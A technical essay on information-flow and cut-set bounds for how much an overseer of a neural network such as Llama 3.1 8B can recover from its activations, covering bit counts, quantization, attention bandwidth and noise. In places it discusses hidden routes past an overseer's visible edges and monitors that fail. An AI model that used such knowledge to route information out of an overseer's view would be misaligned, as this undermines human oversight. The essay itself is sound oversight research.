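One activation can help an overseer decode another, just as a value that bypasses a cut can help decode what crosses it. Let a message M and a bit Z be independent and fair, and suppose one edge of a network carries M xor Z and another carries Z. Neither edge alone gives any information about M, but together they determine it.

An analyst therefore cannot find what a set of activations reveals by adding up what each reveals by itself. Here the sum is zero, but the pair reveals 1 bit. The same can happen with any number of edges. For example, if one edge carries the xor of M with 99 independent fair bits, and 99 other edges carry one of those bits each, any 99 of the 100 edges reveal nothing about M, although all 100 together determine it.

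Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, looked for a definition of information flow that handles such cases. They had mainly neuroscience in mind, but their model covers any network whose nodes compute functions and send the results along edges in discrete time steps. They required a definition under which information about a message never vanishes from all edges at one step and reappears later, and they showed that three simple definitions fail this requirement.

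- An edge has flow if its value depends on M. In the xor example, neither edge does.
- An edge has flow if its value depends on M by itself or given the value of one other edge. This fails if the first edge carries M xor Z₁ xor Z₂ and two others carry Z₁ and Z₂.
- An edge has flow if its value depends on M by itself or given the values of all other edges. This fails if two edges carry M xor Z and two others carry Z, because the other edges then already determine each edge's value.

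Their definition counts an edge e as carrying information about M if there is some set S of other edges at the same step, possibly empty, for which

I(M; Xₑ | X_S) > 0,

where Xₑ is the value on edge e and X_S the values on the edges in S. In the xor example both edges qualify. This may seem odd for the edge that carries Z, since no node computed Z from M. But Z and M xor Z have the same statistical relation to M, so a measure based only on observed values cannot distinguish them.

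With this definition, Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on M, a path of edges with flow leads from the input to that node. Their proof shows that if no such path exists, some cut contains only edges without flow, and everything that nodes beyond the cut send is independent of M.

The definition can be used to find routes but not to measure their capacity. Flow can start at a node that received none, stop at a node that discards it, or split into several copies. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the max-flow min-cut theorem therefore does not apply directly to flow defined this way. Checking the definition can also require an impractical amount of computation. For example, in a layer of 14,336 neurons, each neuron has 2^14,335 sets of other neurons to condition on.

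The guarantee of a path also assumes that the analyst observes every edge without noise, which an overseer with partial access does not. A hidden node can carry information past the visible edges. The overseer can test for this by checking whether the visible edges at one step add information about M to what all the visible edges gave at the step before. If they do, some hidden node supplied it. For example, an overseer who watches a single position of a transformer would often find new information about the prompt after a layer, because attention brings it in from other positions. Finding no new information does not rule out a hidden route, since a hidden node may duplicate what the visible edges jointly carry.

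### Experiments on trained networks

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tried the idea on small artificial networks. They measured a node's flow as the largest value of I(M; node | other nodes) over all sets of other nodes in its layer. They then multiplied this by the absolute weight of an outgoing edge to get the edge's flow. These flows do not add up like capacities either. In the xor example, each of the two nodes has a flow of 1 bit, although M has only 1 bit in total.

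They estimated mutual information by training classifiers on the activations. If a classifier guesses a balanced yes-or-no attribute correctly with probability a, Fano's inequality implies that the activations contain at least 1 − H(a) bits about it, where H is the binary entropy function. An accuracy of 90% gives at least 0.53 bits. They estimated conditional information by subtracting one such lower bound from another, but the result isn't a bound because it can be higher or lower than the true value.

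The networks made yes-or-no predictions from biased data. The researchers tracked the flow of information about the correct label and about a protected attribute such as sex, then deleted individual edges and measured the effect on accuracy and bias. On synthetic data, they used 100 networks with three hidden neurons each. Deleting an edge with a larger flow tended to have a larger effect, though a straight-line fit explained only a small part of the variation. When they gradually weakened the parts that carried the most information about the protected attribute relative to the label, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2.

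Networks trained on US census data to predict income showed similar trends. Another network, with five hidden layers of six units each, was trained on images of handwritten digits. Weakening its parts by the same ratio again gave similar trade-offs, but an edge's flow barely predicted the effect of deleting that edge. The researchers suggest that a single edge probably matters little in a network of that size, which is still tiny compared with Llama 3.1 8B.

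Two counterexamples in the paper show that how much information about M flows to a node does not determine the node's effect on the output. A node may hold a lot of information about M, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, deleting it changes nothing. Another node may hold no information about M but act as a gate that controls whether M reaches the output. A limit in bits therefore applies only to what an overseer can read from an activation, not to how the network uses it.

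### A specification to complete before computing a bound

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that every claim about oversight state its target property, the level of access and the material examined, and label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. One of their case studies, a task on security vulnerabilities, shows why the links need separate evidence. Tests on the activations indicated that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their behaviour, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better on held-out cases than always guessing the most common class.

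A cut-set bound needs a similar statement, with the same labels on its entries. The example column describes an overseer of Llama 3.1 8B who has the weights and wants to recover a prompt.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target T | The quantity, and the rule that gives it a value on each run | A prompt of 100 tokens |
| Distribution | How likely each value is before the overseer looks | All tokens equally likely (assumed) |
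| Prior knowledge K | Which of the weights, prompt, seed, logged text and software settings the overseer has | Weights and software settings |
| Observation O | Which values, at which layers and positions, at what precision and over how many runs | Residual stream at the last position after layer 16, 16 bits per number, one run |
| Other routes | Anything else related to the target that reaches the overseer | None (assumed) |
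| Success | Exact recovery, a maximum error rate or a number of bits | The exact prompt |
| H(T given K) | The uncertainty to be removed | 1,697 bits |

If the last entry is zero, the overseer already has all the information about the target, so no cut-set bound can show that recovery is impossible.

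## Setting capacities by counting bits

The simplest way to set a cut's capacity is to count the bits used to store its values. A value stored in b bits has at most 2^b possible states, so it has at most b bits of entropy and can carry at most b bits of information about anything else. A set of n such values can carry at most nb bits. This limit holds without a noise model or any assumptions about the weights, the prompts or the overseer's tools. But it is usually far too high, because a set of values can reach it only if all its bit patterns are equally likely, and the activations of a trained network depend heavily on one another.

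### Counts for the example model

At 16 bits per number, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B give these ceilings:

| Part of the computation | Size | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one position, after one layer | 4,096 numbers | 65,536 |
| Outputs of all attention heads at one position, in one layer | 32 × 128 numbers | 65,536 |
| Keys and values stored for one position, all layers | 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 numbers | 1,048,576 |
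| One sampled token | 1 of 128,256 | 16.97 |

Within a layer, a position receives information from other positions only through the outputs of its attention heads, so it can take in at most 65,536 bits per layer, however long the text. The store it reads from grows with the text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the general formula for the store's capacity in models that mix attention layers with recurrent layers. The recurrent layers contribute a fixed number of bits because their state has a constant size, and the attention layers contribute a number proportional to the tokens read so far.

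When two bit counts apply to the same values, the analyst may use the smaller. The keys and values for a 100-token prompt occupy 105 million bits, but an overseer with the weights could compute them from the prompt, which is only 1,697 bits. For that overseer, the capacity can be set at 1,697 bits.

In the example specification, the overseer reads one residual-stream vector and wants to recover a 100-token prompt. Counting bits does not limit this overseer, because the vector can hold up to 65,536 bits, 39 times what the prompt requires. That is enough for 3,862 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the count can rule out exact recovery only for longer prompts.

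### Fewer bits per number

Quantization means rounding a network's numbers to a format with fewer bits, usually to save memory and time. Rounding the residual stream to 8 bits per number would halve the ceiling for one vector to 32,768 bits, and rounding to 4 bits would reduce it to 16,384. Storing keys and values at 4 bits per number would reduce their ceiling to 262,144 bits per position. Quantized formats also store scaling factors, which an exact count has to include.

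*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) describes 8-bit and 4-bit formats as common and cites work that goes down to a single bit. Many of these methods round only the weights, which leaves the ceilings for activations unchanged, because rounding lowers a cut's ceiling only if it applies to the values in the cut.

Rounding a model's activations to half as many bits lowers the ceiling on how much information an overseer can extract. An analyst can use this lower ceiling only when the overseer reads values computed from the rounded activations. If the model performs as well after rounding, everything its performance depends on fits within the lower ceiling. But the original activations may also hold information about the target in the digits that rounding removes, and an overseer could read it there even if the model's answers don't depend on it.

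Using fewer bits can reduce performance. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which 8-bit activations lowered the average score on a set of language tasks from 84.06% to 79.61%. Further training can sometimes recover such losses, but not always. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that, for every p, there is a string-comparison task that a one-layer transformer can do with p bits of fixed-point precision but not with p − 1, whatever its weights. The strings get longer as p grows.

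Quantization alone rarely produces a binding cut for the example model. Even at 4 bits per number, one residual-stream vector can hold nearly ten times the 1,697 bits of the random prompt.

### A precedent in software security

Computer security researchers have used counts of this kind to measure how much a program reveals about secret data. In *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, McCamant and Ernst (2008) model a run of a program as a flow network, whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the values passed between them. An edge's capacity is the number of bits in its value that might depend on the secret. The maximum flow from the secret inputs to the public outputs is an upper limit on the leak, which their tool reports in bits (17 bits, for example). The minimum cut shows where in the program the limit arises.

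Suppose a program reads a secret salary and prints "approved" if it is above a threshold and "rejected" otherwise. The output leaks information about the salary through the choice of branch. This is called an implicit flow, and an analysis that follows only copying and arithmetic would miss it. McCamant and Ernst handle implicit flows by identifying the code region each branch controls and letting the branch's one bit flow into whatever that region writes. They treat pointer operations similarly, since looking up an entry at a secret position can reveal the position.

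An older technique, tainting, marks everything that the secret can reach. In the salary program, it would mark all eight letters of the output, or 64 bits at 8 bits per letter. This count overstates the leak because all eight letters depend on a single comparison with two possible results. In the flow network, that comparison is an edge with a capacity of 1 bit, and the minimum cut includes that edge.

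The method worked on large programs. McCamant and Ernst tested it on five, three of them with more than 250,000 lines of code, and found one security policy violation caused by a previously unknown bug. MIT CSAIL's *Quantitative information flow measurement* gives the example of editing a photograph to hide a face before posting it. The face was hard to recognize in all four edited versions. The tool showed that two of them kept less than 1% of the information about the face, and it estimated that the other two kept all of it. One of those two was made by swirling the picture, and swirling it again by the opposite angle made the face much more recognizable. Activations that look meaningless to an overseer may likewise still contain all of the original information.

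The tool's bounds apply only to the runs it observes, since another input could take a different branch. A transformer like Llama 3.1 8B performs the same operations on every prompt of a given length, so one graph serves for all of them. But it lacks the narrow comparisons that make the bounds on programs informative. Every step before the model samples a token passes on thousands of numbers.

### Models with a fixed state

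Bit counts do bind when a model has to carry a long text through a small memory. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and keeps only a state of fixed size, so the state separates everything read so far from everything the model will write. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider the task of repeating a string of L tokens, each drawn at random from an alphabet of D. When the model starts to write, its state determines the whole output. A model with |S| possible states can therefore produce at most |S| different strings, and it must fail on all the others:

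error rate ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L.

If the state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits, the model fails more than half the time. The number of weights makes no difference, because the weights are the same for every string. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the transformer's size, because its store of keys and values grows with the string.

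In their experiments, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters with about a hundredth of the examples that the best recurrent models needed. A 300-letter string contains only about 1,400 bits, so limited storage probably doesn't explain the difference.

Later work supports that reading. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied models that replace the growing store of keys and values with a fixed table of numbers. In small single-layer models trained to copy random tokens, the number of tokens copied correctly grew in proportion to the table's size, at about one for every 30 entries. Each token came from a vocabulary of 4,096 and so carried 12 bits. Thirty 16-bit entries occupy 480 bits, so the models recalled about one fortieth of what the raw bit count allows.

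After ordinary training, a language model of this type used even less. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave it a 4,096-token passage followed by the same passage again, it predicted about 50% of the tokens in the second copy, roughly the same as without the first. After further training on copying, accuracy rose to 99.8% with a table of the same size. The ordinary training had therefore been the limit, possibly because it offers little reward for copying. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. The extra training also reduced the model's accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%.

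### Limited bandwidth between positions

A transformer's store grows with its input, but it may still fail to bring enough of that information together in one place. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, conjecture that language models can communicate only a small, constant amount of information accurately from earlier positions to later ones. They formalize this as a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Split the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. An (a, b)-BAPO must compute the answer from the suffix together with

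- a summary of the prefix, a bits long, written without knowledge of the suffix
- up to b tokens of the prefix, with their positions, chosen by an attention function that sees the suffix but considers each prefix token separately.

A BAPO must give the right answer at every split of the input. If its attention function selects more than b tokens, the answer must be right whichever b of them arrive. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Looking up the token at a position named at the end of the input is BAPO-easy, because attention can fetch that one token.

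Deciding whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros is BAPO-hard. A 200-bit string split in the middle has a 100-bit prefix and a 100-bit suffix. If one prefix contains 40 ones and another 41, a suffix with 60 ones gives totals of 100 and 101, and only the second is a majority. The same argument works for any two different counts, so a summary without attention must distinguish all 101 possible counts, which takes 7 bits. Doubling the string's length adds about one bit, so no constant number of bits is enough for all lengths.

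Attention hardly reduces how large the summary must be. Schnabel and colleagues construct prefixes that have different counts but share many tokens, so the b tokens that arrive through attention may all be shared ones, which can't be used to tell the prefixes apart. The summary must therefore still grow with the logarithm of the length, even if b grows almost as fast as the length.

They tested versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini without extended reasoning, using 100 random examples of each problem at each length. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems. At length 200, no model did better than guessing on the hard ones. The same pattern appeared with hotel reviews, where models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

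A lack of storage cannot explain these failures. The majority problem at length 200 needs less than one byte to cross the split, while one position in a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B can take in 65,536 bits per layer. The bandwidth in the conjecture is therefore an estimate of how many bits trained models can use in practice, and Schnabel and colleagues do not know what limits it.

No theorem connects the BAPO model to real transformers, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers on the majority problem. The transformers learned it, and some trained on at most 32 bits succeeded on 256. The BAPO predictions agreed with 12 of 19 results on learning a task from examples, 8 of 16 on longer inputs and 8 of 17 for pretrained language models. One wrong prediction concerned parity, which is whether the number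 of ones is odd. Parity needs only one bit to cross any split, but the small transformers could not fit even their training examples. An analyst who needs a guaranteed limit therefore cannot use BAPO bandwidths as capacities.

Reasoning in text avoids the bottleneck, because a model can write intermediate results and read them back. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a = 2 and b = 3 can solve any problem that a computer can decide, if it may write enough tokens. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove that with constant bandwidth, the number of tokens for the majority problem must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on this and two other hard problems when it could reason, using a number of tokens that grew roughly linearly, but it fell to chance with reasoning turned off. To the extent that the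 conjecture holds, a model working on such a problem has to move information into its reasoning trace, where an overseer with access can look for it.

### Communication bounds with proofs

Other limits on transformers can be proved from their architecture without assuming a conjecture. Suppose two people each hold half of the input tokens and want to compute the output of one attention layer at the last position, whose query they both know. An attention head returns a weighted average, so each person needs to send only the weighted sum of the values they hold and the total of their weights. With H heads of dimension d and p bits per number, that takes about H × d × p bits, or about 65,536 for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. If solving a problem requires the two people to exchange more bits than this, the layer cannot solve it.

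The argument depends on finite precision. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, discusses function composition, where the input lists the values of two functions and the model must apply one after the other. A one-layer transformer with few bits per number needs a dimension that grows as a power of the input length n, but a constant dimension is enough if the number of bits per number is proportional to n. Kozachinskiy needed a different technique to prove limits that hold at any precision.

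The argument is harder with several layers, because later positions combine material from both halves before the next exchange. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) credits a 2024 paper with the first such bound for standard transformers that does not rest on an unproved assumption. For any fixed number of layers L, the model's width must grow as a power of the input length to compose L functions in sequence. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) describes the underlying communication model, in which L + 2 players communicate for L rounds with a bandwidth of 2Hdp.

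These theorems concern very long inputs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the bound to models that combine L full-attention layers with linear-attention layers. Its proof guarantees a hard input of at most (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens, where the exponent is 1,024 for L = 2.

The limit is more direct for graph neural networks, which take a graph such as a molecule as input. In each layer, every node sends a message to its neighbours. If each message consists of w numbers of p bits, an edge carries at most d × w × p bits in each direction over d layers, so the network cannot solve a problem that requires more bits to cross a single edge. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) uses results from distributed computing to derive such limits for many problems. For example, detecting a cycle of a given odd length in a graph of n nodes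 requires depth times width to be at least on the order of n/log n. These limits apply to the worst case, so a smaller network may still do well on most graphs.

Over-squashing is the name later researchers gave to the compression of many signals into a few node states. *gLSTM* (2025) argues that they used the term for two different problems. One is a lack of storage capacity, and the other is that a node's output hardly changes when a distant input does. Researchers measure the second problem with the Jacobian.

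Marcoccia (2026), in *Escaping Oversquashing*, gives a bound that counts bits directly. A shared memory connects n sources to n targets, and each target must retrieve the label meant for it. The labels can be in any of n! orders, so the memory must satisfy

number of separate states × width × bits per number ≥ log₂(n!).

For 100 targets, the right-hand side is 525 bits, or 33 numbers at 16 bits each. A large enough memory can still fail if every target receives the same broadcast and only adds it to what it already has, because no target can then pick out its own label. In Marcoccia's experiments, two designs that let targets select an entry solved tasks on which pooled memories of similar or larger size reached about 10.6%.

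### What a model never moved cannot be found

An overseer who sees only what the model computes beyond a cut cannot find information that never crossed it, by the data-processing inequality. Suppose a recurrent model with a 65,536-bit state reads 10,000 random tokens from Llama's vocabulary, containing about 170,000 bits. At least 104,000 of those bits are missing from the state and from everything the model computes from it. If the text is instead as predictable as the chat answers, at 0.74 bits per token, it contains only 7,400 bits, and the count does not show that anything is missing.

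A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence that information is absent than such a count is. The information may be present in a form that the later layers do not use, and an overseer's tools might still find it. To show that it is absent, an analyst needs a limit on the values themselves.

Success, in contrast, does show that information crossed the cut. One of Lindqvist and Orvieto's single-layer models read 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 and then, with its table frozen, predicted 91.4% of them correctly. The tokens were independent, so by Fano's inequality the table must have held at least 54,000 bits about them. An overseer with access to the table and the weights could recover the same tokens by running the model's read-out.

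## Setting capacities from noise

A bit count treats every stored digit as usable. If a value contains noise, however, an overseer learns nothing from the digits that the noise scrambles, and the capacity is lower than the bit count. For a real number with mean square P and added Gaussian noise of variance σ², the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits.

Noise a tenth as large as the signal gives a capacity of 3.3 bits. Each further tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, without limit, so the capacity is infinite if there is no noise. An analyst who assumes some noise needs to justify the amount.

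### Networks without noise

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mutual information between the input and a layer's values is infinite if both vary continuously. If the inputs instead come from a finite list and the activation function always increases, as tanh does, almost every choice of weights gives each input its own pattern of activations. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input, regardless of what the network has learned or how narrow the layer is.

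This fact undermined a well-known claim about how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 different 12-bit inputs and reported that the layers first gained information about the correct answer, then lost information about the input. They called the second phase compression and argued that it explained why networks perform well on new data. They estimated the information by dividing each neuron's range into 30 bins and recording only which bin each value fell into. Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with rectified linear units and found no compression. The two groups then disagreed about whose estimates were right.

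In principle, the layers had 12 bits of information about the input throughout training, so there was no change to measure. Goldfeld and colleagues used a single tanh neuron to show that the binned estimates had instead measured how tightly the activations clustered. The neuron receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability and learns to separate 3 from the rest, with a little noise added to its output. At first its weight is zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information. As the weight grows, the outputs spread out until all four are distinguishable and carry 2 bits. Then the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 approach −1, where tanh is flat. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two of them merge and to 0.81 bits when all three do. Without noise, the outputs would stay distinct and the information would stay at 2 bits. Bins have the same effect as the noise, because nearly equal outputs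 fall into the same bin.

In larger networks with noise, the information again fell when activations clustered. Changing the training to prevent tight clusters also removed the compression, yet accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% before. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed the conflicting studies and found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one.

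Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, computed mutual information exactly, rather than estimating it, by training networks with 8-bit activations. On the 12-bit inputs, they found compression in the last hidden layer of tanh networks but in no hidden layer of networks with rectified linear units. On handwritten digits, a network that narrowed to two neurons lost some information and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers lost almost no information even at 8 bits.

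An analyst should therefore not use a binned estimate as a limit on what an overseer can extract, because the overseer may be able to read the digits that the bins discard. The results for wide networks also suggest that a layer as wide as those of Llama 3.1 8B would lose little information through rounding alone.

### Which noise an analyst may assume

Noise limits an overseer only if it acts on the values before the overseer reads them.

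Digital networks always round their numbers, but the same number always rounds to the same value, so the correct limit is the bit count, which is 16 bits per number in bfloat16. Modelling the rounding as Gaussian noise would give about 9 bits, which is not a safe limit because bfloat16 uses finer steps for smaller numbers and has 2¹⁶ patterns. On some servers the order of additions varies unpredictably between runs, but this mainly disturbs the last digits.

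Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's neurons to zero. This justifies a lower capacity while dropout is on, which for most models is only during training.

Analog hardware represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, which always carry some thermal noise. *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat* (2026) assumes that each layer has some minimum error rate and bounds the network's total error by the sum over its layers. A network with a fixed limit on total error then has a maximum depth. For example, if each layer errs at least 0.01% of the time and total error may not exceed 1%, the maximum is 100 layers. Capacities based on such noise are real physical limits, but Llama 3.1 8B normally runs on digital chips.

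Some researchers add noise to a network only to measure something. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues added noise to BERT, which they had not trained with such noise, to find which features its predictions depend on. Such noise does not limit an overseer who reads the original activations, and the disturbed network may not work as it normally does. The analyst also has to choose the noise level, and Geiger points out that its standard deviation plays much the same role as the size of a bin. A bound that depends on such an arbitrary choice may well be vacuous.

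Noise gives the strongest basis for setting a capacity when it is present in training and stays on in use. Goldfeld and colleagues required the noise to be part of the network's normal operation, to affect all neurons equally and to leave the network similar to those used in practice. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with different amounts of Gaussian noise. The table gives the networks' errors on 10,000 test images and ceilings from the capacity formula. The ceilings use P = 1 because the mean square of a tanh neuron's output is at most 1.

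| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors | Ceiling per neuron, in bits | Ceiling for the 128-neuron layer, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.05 | 50 | 4.3 | 553 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 3.3 | 426 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 2.4 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 1.2 | 149 |

Naming a digit takes at most 3.3 bits. Even the noise that ruined the network's accuracy leaves a ceiling 45 times as high.

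The same formula gives the amount of noise the example specification would need. The noise in each number would have to be about 1.14 times as large as the signal to bring the capacity of a 4,096-number vector below the 1,697 bits of a random 100-token prompt. With less noise, an overseer might still recover the whole prompt from one vector.

Estimating the information directly would give a lower figure than the formula, but this is practical only for narrow layers. Goldfeld and colleagues developed an estimator with guaranteed accuracy, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the layer's width. Even for a network with at most 10 neurons in each hidden layer, guaranteeing the accuracy required 4 billion samples. The researchers used 4 million after checking that more did not change the result.

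### Bottlenecks trained into attention

A network can learn to work with much less communication if training penalizes communication. Murphy (2026) trained a small vision transformer this way in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. The model splits an image into 196 patches and keeps a residual stream of 192 numbers for each. Only attention moves information between patches. Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads, so each head's output reaches the residual stream only as a noisy message.

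Each bottleneck turns the head's result into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, draws a random message from it, and decodes the message. Training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a standard Gaussian. The average divergence is an upper limit on the mutual information between the head's result and the message. Adding up the divergences for all the heads that write to one patch gives a limit on how much information that patch's stream can receive about the other patches.

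This limit can be far below the 3,072 bits that a patch's stream could hold at 16 bits per number. Murphy trained a series of models with different penalties on images from 100 categories. Accuracy was 69.2% without any attention and 78.2% with the unmodified transformer. With an average of 0.14 bits per patch, accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than without attention, and with 1.4 bits it rose by about 2 more. In the 1.4-bit model, an overseer who reads one patch's stream can learn at most 1.4 bits on average about the rest of the image, provided that the noise stays on and the overseer can't read the values from before it was added.

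With the strongest penalty Murphy reports in detail, only one head's messages carried measurable information. Successively weaker penalties left 4, 14 and all 36 heads active. The single head's message to a patch appeared to encode whether similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into the image, and the message shifted further as the number rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Models trained from two other random starting points also had a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

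*Transformers as Communication Systems* (ICML 2026), a later version of the work, extends the method to models that learn without labels. These bottlenecks are the clearest example of noise that supports a useful cut-set bound, but they have to be part of the model's training from the start. The models with few active heads were also less accurate, and nobody has shown how much accuracy a language model would lose under a similar restriction.

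### How noise accumulates with depth

Real noise makes the cut-set bound finite, but also makes it loose in deep networks. The bound uses one cut at a time, so it leaves out the losses that build up from stage to stage. For example, each unit in a chain might receive a bit, flip it with probability 0.1 and pass it on. Every cut then has a capacity of 0.53 bits, so the cut-set bound is 0.53 bits however long the chain is.

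A strong data-processing inequality captures the accumulated loss. Suppose U influences a channel's output Y only through the channel's input X. The ordinary inequality gives I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X), and the strong version states that

I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X),

where η is a number below 1 that depends only on the channel. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give η = (1 − 2δ)² for a channel that flips bits with probability δ. For δ = 0.1 this is 0.64, so one bit shrinks to at most 0.64ᵐ bits after m stages.

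| Stages | Cut-set bound, in bits | Strong data-processing bound | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.012 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.00013 | 0.000096 |

The factor of 0.64 is higher than the capacity because weak signals can lose a smaller share of their information than strong ones, as Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. A full bit keeps 53% of its information in the first stage, and the share kept in each later stage rises toward 64%.

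Relays that decode and re-encode long blocks avoid this decay, so a chain of them can carry almost 0.53 bits per use however long the chain is. *Scaling Laws for Line Networks* (Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti) shows that the blocks need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of relays. If the block length is fixed, *On capacity of line networks* proves that an infinite chain can carry only what a code of that length could send without error, which is nothing if every bit might flip. According to *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), the capacity approaches this limit exponentially fast as the chain gets longer.

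A single bit can cross a long chain of relays reliably if the relays use coding and have enough time. *Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks* (Ling and Scarlett, 2023) describes protocols whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of relays. A unit in a neural network acts once per pass, so it can't wait for more copies of a bit before passing it on.

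Gaussian noise does not always cause such a steady loss. Polyanskiy and Wu note that if only the average power of the signal is limited, no η below 1 exists. A sender can then put its power into rare, very large values that the noise seldom hides. Tanh neurons can't do this because their outputs lie between −1 and 1, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1, which hardly affected the digit networks, η is still within about 10⁻²³ of 1. A neuron that outputs either −1 or 1 could pass on its sign through any realistic number of layers.

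### Circuits with many paths

Neural networks also differ from a chain in having many routes between two points. Evans and Schulman studied this problem in circuits of noisy gates, and Sun gives a full proof of their main bound. Let each gate compute one bit and flip it with a fixed probability, and let X be one input bit. The information about X in any set of wires W satisfies

I(X;W) ≤ Σ c^(length of path),

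where the sum runs over all paths from X to W, the length is the number of gates on the path, and c is the strong data-processing factor, 0.64 for a flip probability of 0.1.

The proof adds one gate at a time. The strong inequality implies that a gate's noisy output adds at most a fraction c of the information its inputs would add beyond the wires already counted. Each input comes from an earlier gate, so the proof repeats this step until only X is left.

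The sum can exceed the one bit that X contains, and the bound is then uninformative. Polyanskiy and Wu give a version that never exceeds one bit. If we delete each gate independently with probability 1 − c, the probability that some path from X to W survives is an upper limit on the fraction of the information that reaches W.

We can apply this to a 20-layer network in which each unit reads every unit in the previous layer and flips its result with probability 0.1. With one unit per layer, the limit is again 0.00013 bits. With two, a path survives if each layer keeps at least one unit, and the limit rises to 0.062 bits. With nine, the limit is 0.998 bits. A simple design comes close to this by having each unit output the majority of the nine values it reads, which usually corrects the flips in the previous layer. After 20 layers, an overseer who takes the majority of the last nine units recovers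 the original bit 98% of the time, which amounts to about 0.87 bits of information.

Width can therefore partly replace the long blocks that relays use, but it takes many units to carry one bit. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, make a similar argument about dropout. If each of N layers drops a fraction D of its neurons and the network has no redundancy, the capacity C falls to about C(1 − D)^N. With 20 layers and 20% dropout, 1.2% of the capacity is left. With an error-correcting code spread across the neurons, the network can keep about C(1 − D), or 80%. They trained a network to reproduce its input under dropout, and after training its information no longer decayed exponentially with depth.

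Redundancy takes extra layers when each gate has few inputs. Sun shows that if gates have at most k inputs and ck is above 1, a circuit that depends on n inputs and errs with probability at most δ must have a depth of at least

log(n(1 − H(δ))) / log(ck).

A circuit with 1,000 inputs and two-input gates that flip 10% of their results needs a depth of at least 28 to keep its error rate to 1%, compared with 10 for perfect gates. If ck is 1 or less, reliable computation is impossible for large n. For two-input gates, ck falls to 1 at a flip probability of 14.6%, and a circuit with 100 inputs then errs at least 44% of the time for some combinations of input values.

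These thresholds are of little use for analyzing a transformer. For a unit that reads 4,096 values, the theorem rules out reliable computation only once noise flips the unit's result 49.2% of the time. The theorem also covers only gates with two possible outputs. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to gates with any fixed number of possible values, which are closer to the units of a network that uses rounded numbers.

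The overseer's own equipment may be noisy too. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) considers a receiver whose hardware sometimes flips bits, for example because of radiation in orbit or a very low operating voltage, and applies a minimum cut to the receiver's computation. With 1,000 noisy operations that each carry about 0.53 bits, the receiver can obtain at most 531 bits. If it must decode the signal and discard the original before analysing the result, all the information has to cross two cuts in a row. Splitting the operations equally between the two stages then halves the limit to about 266 bits.

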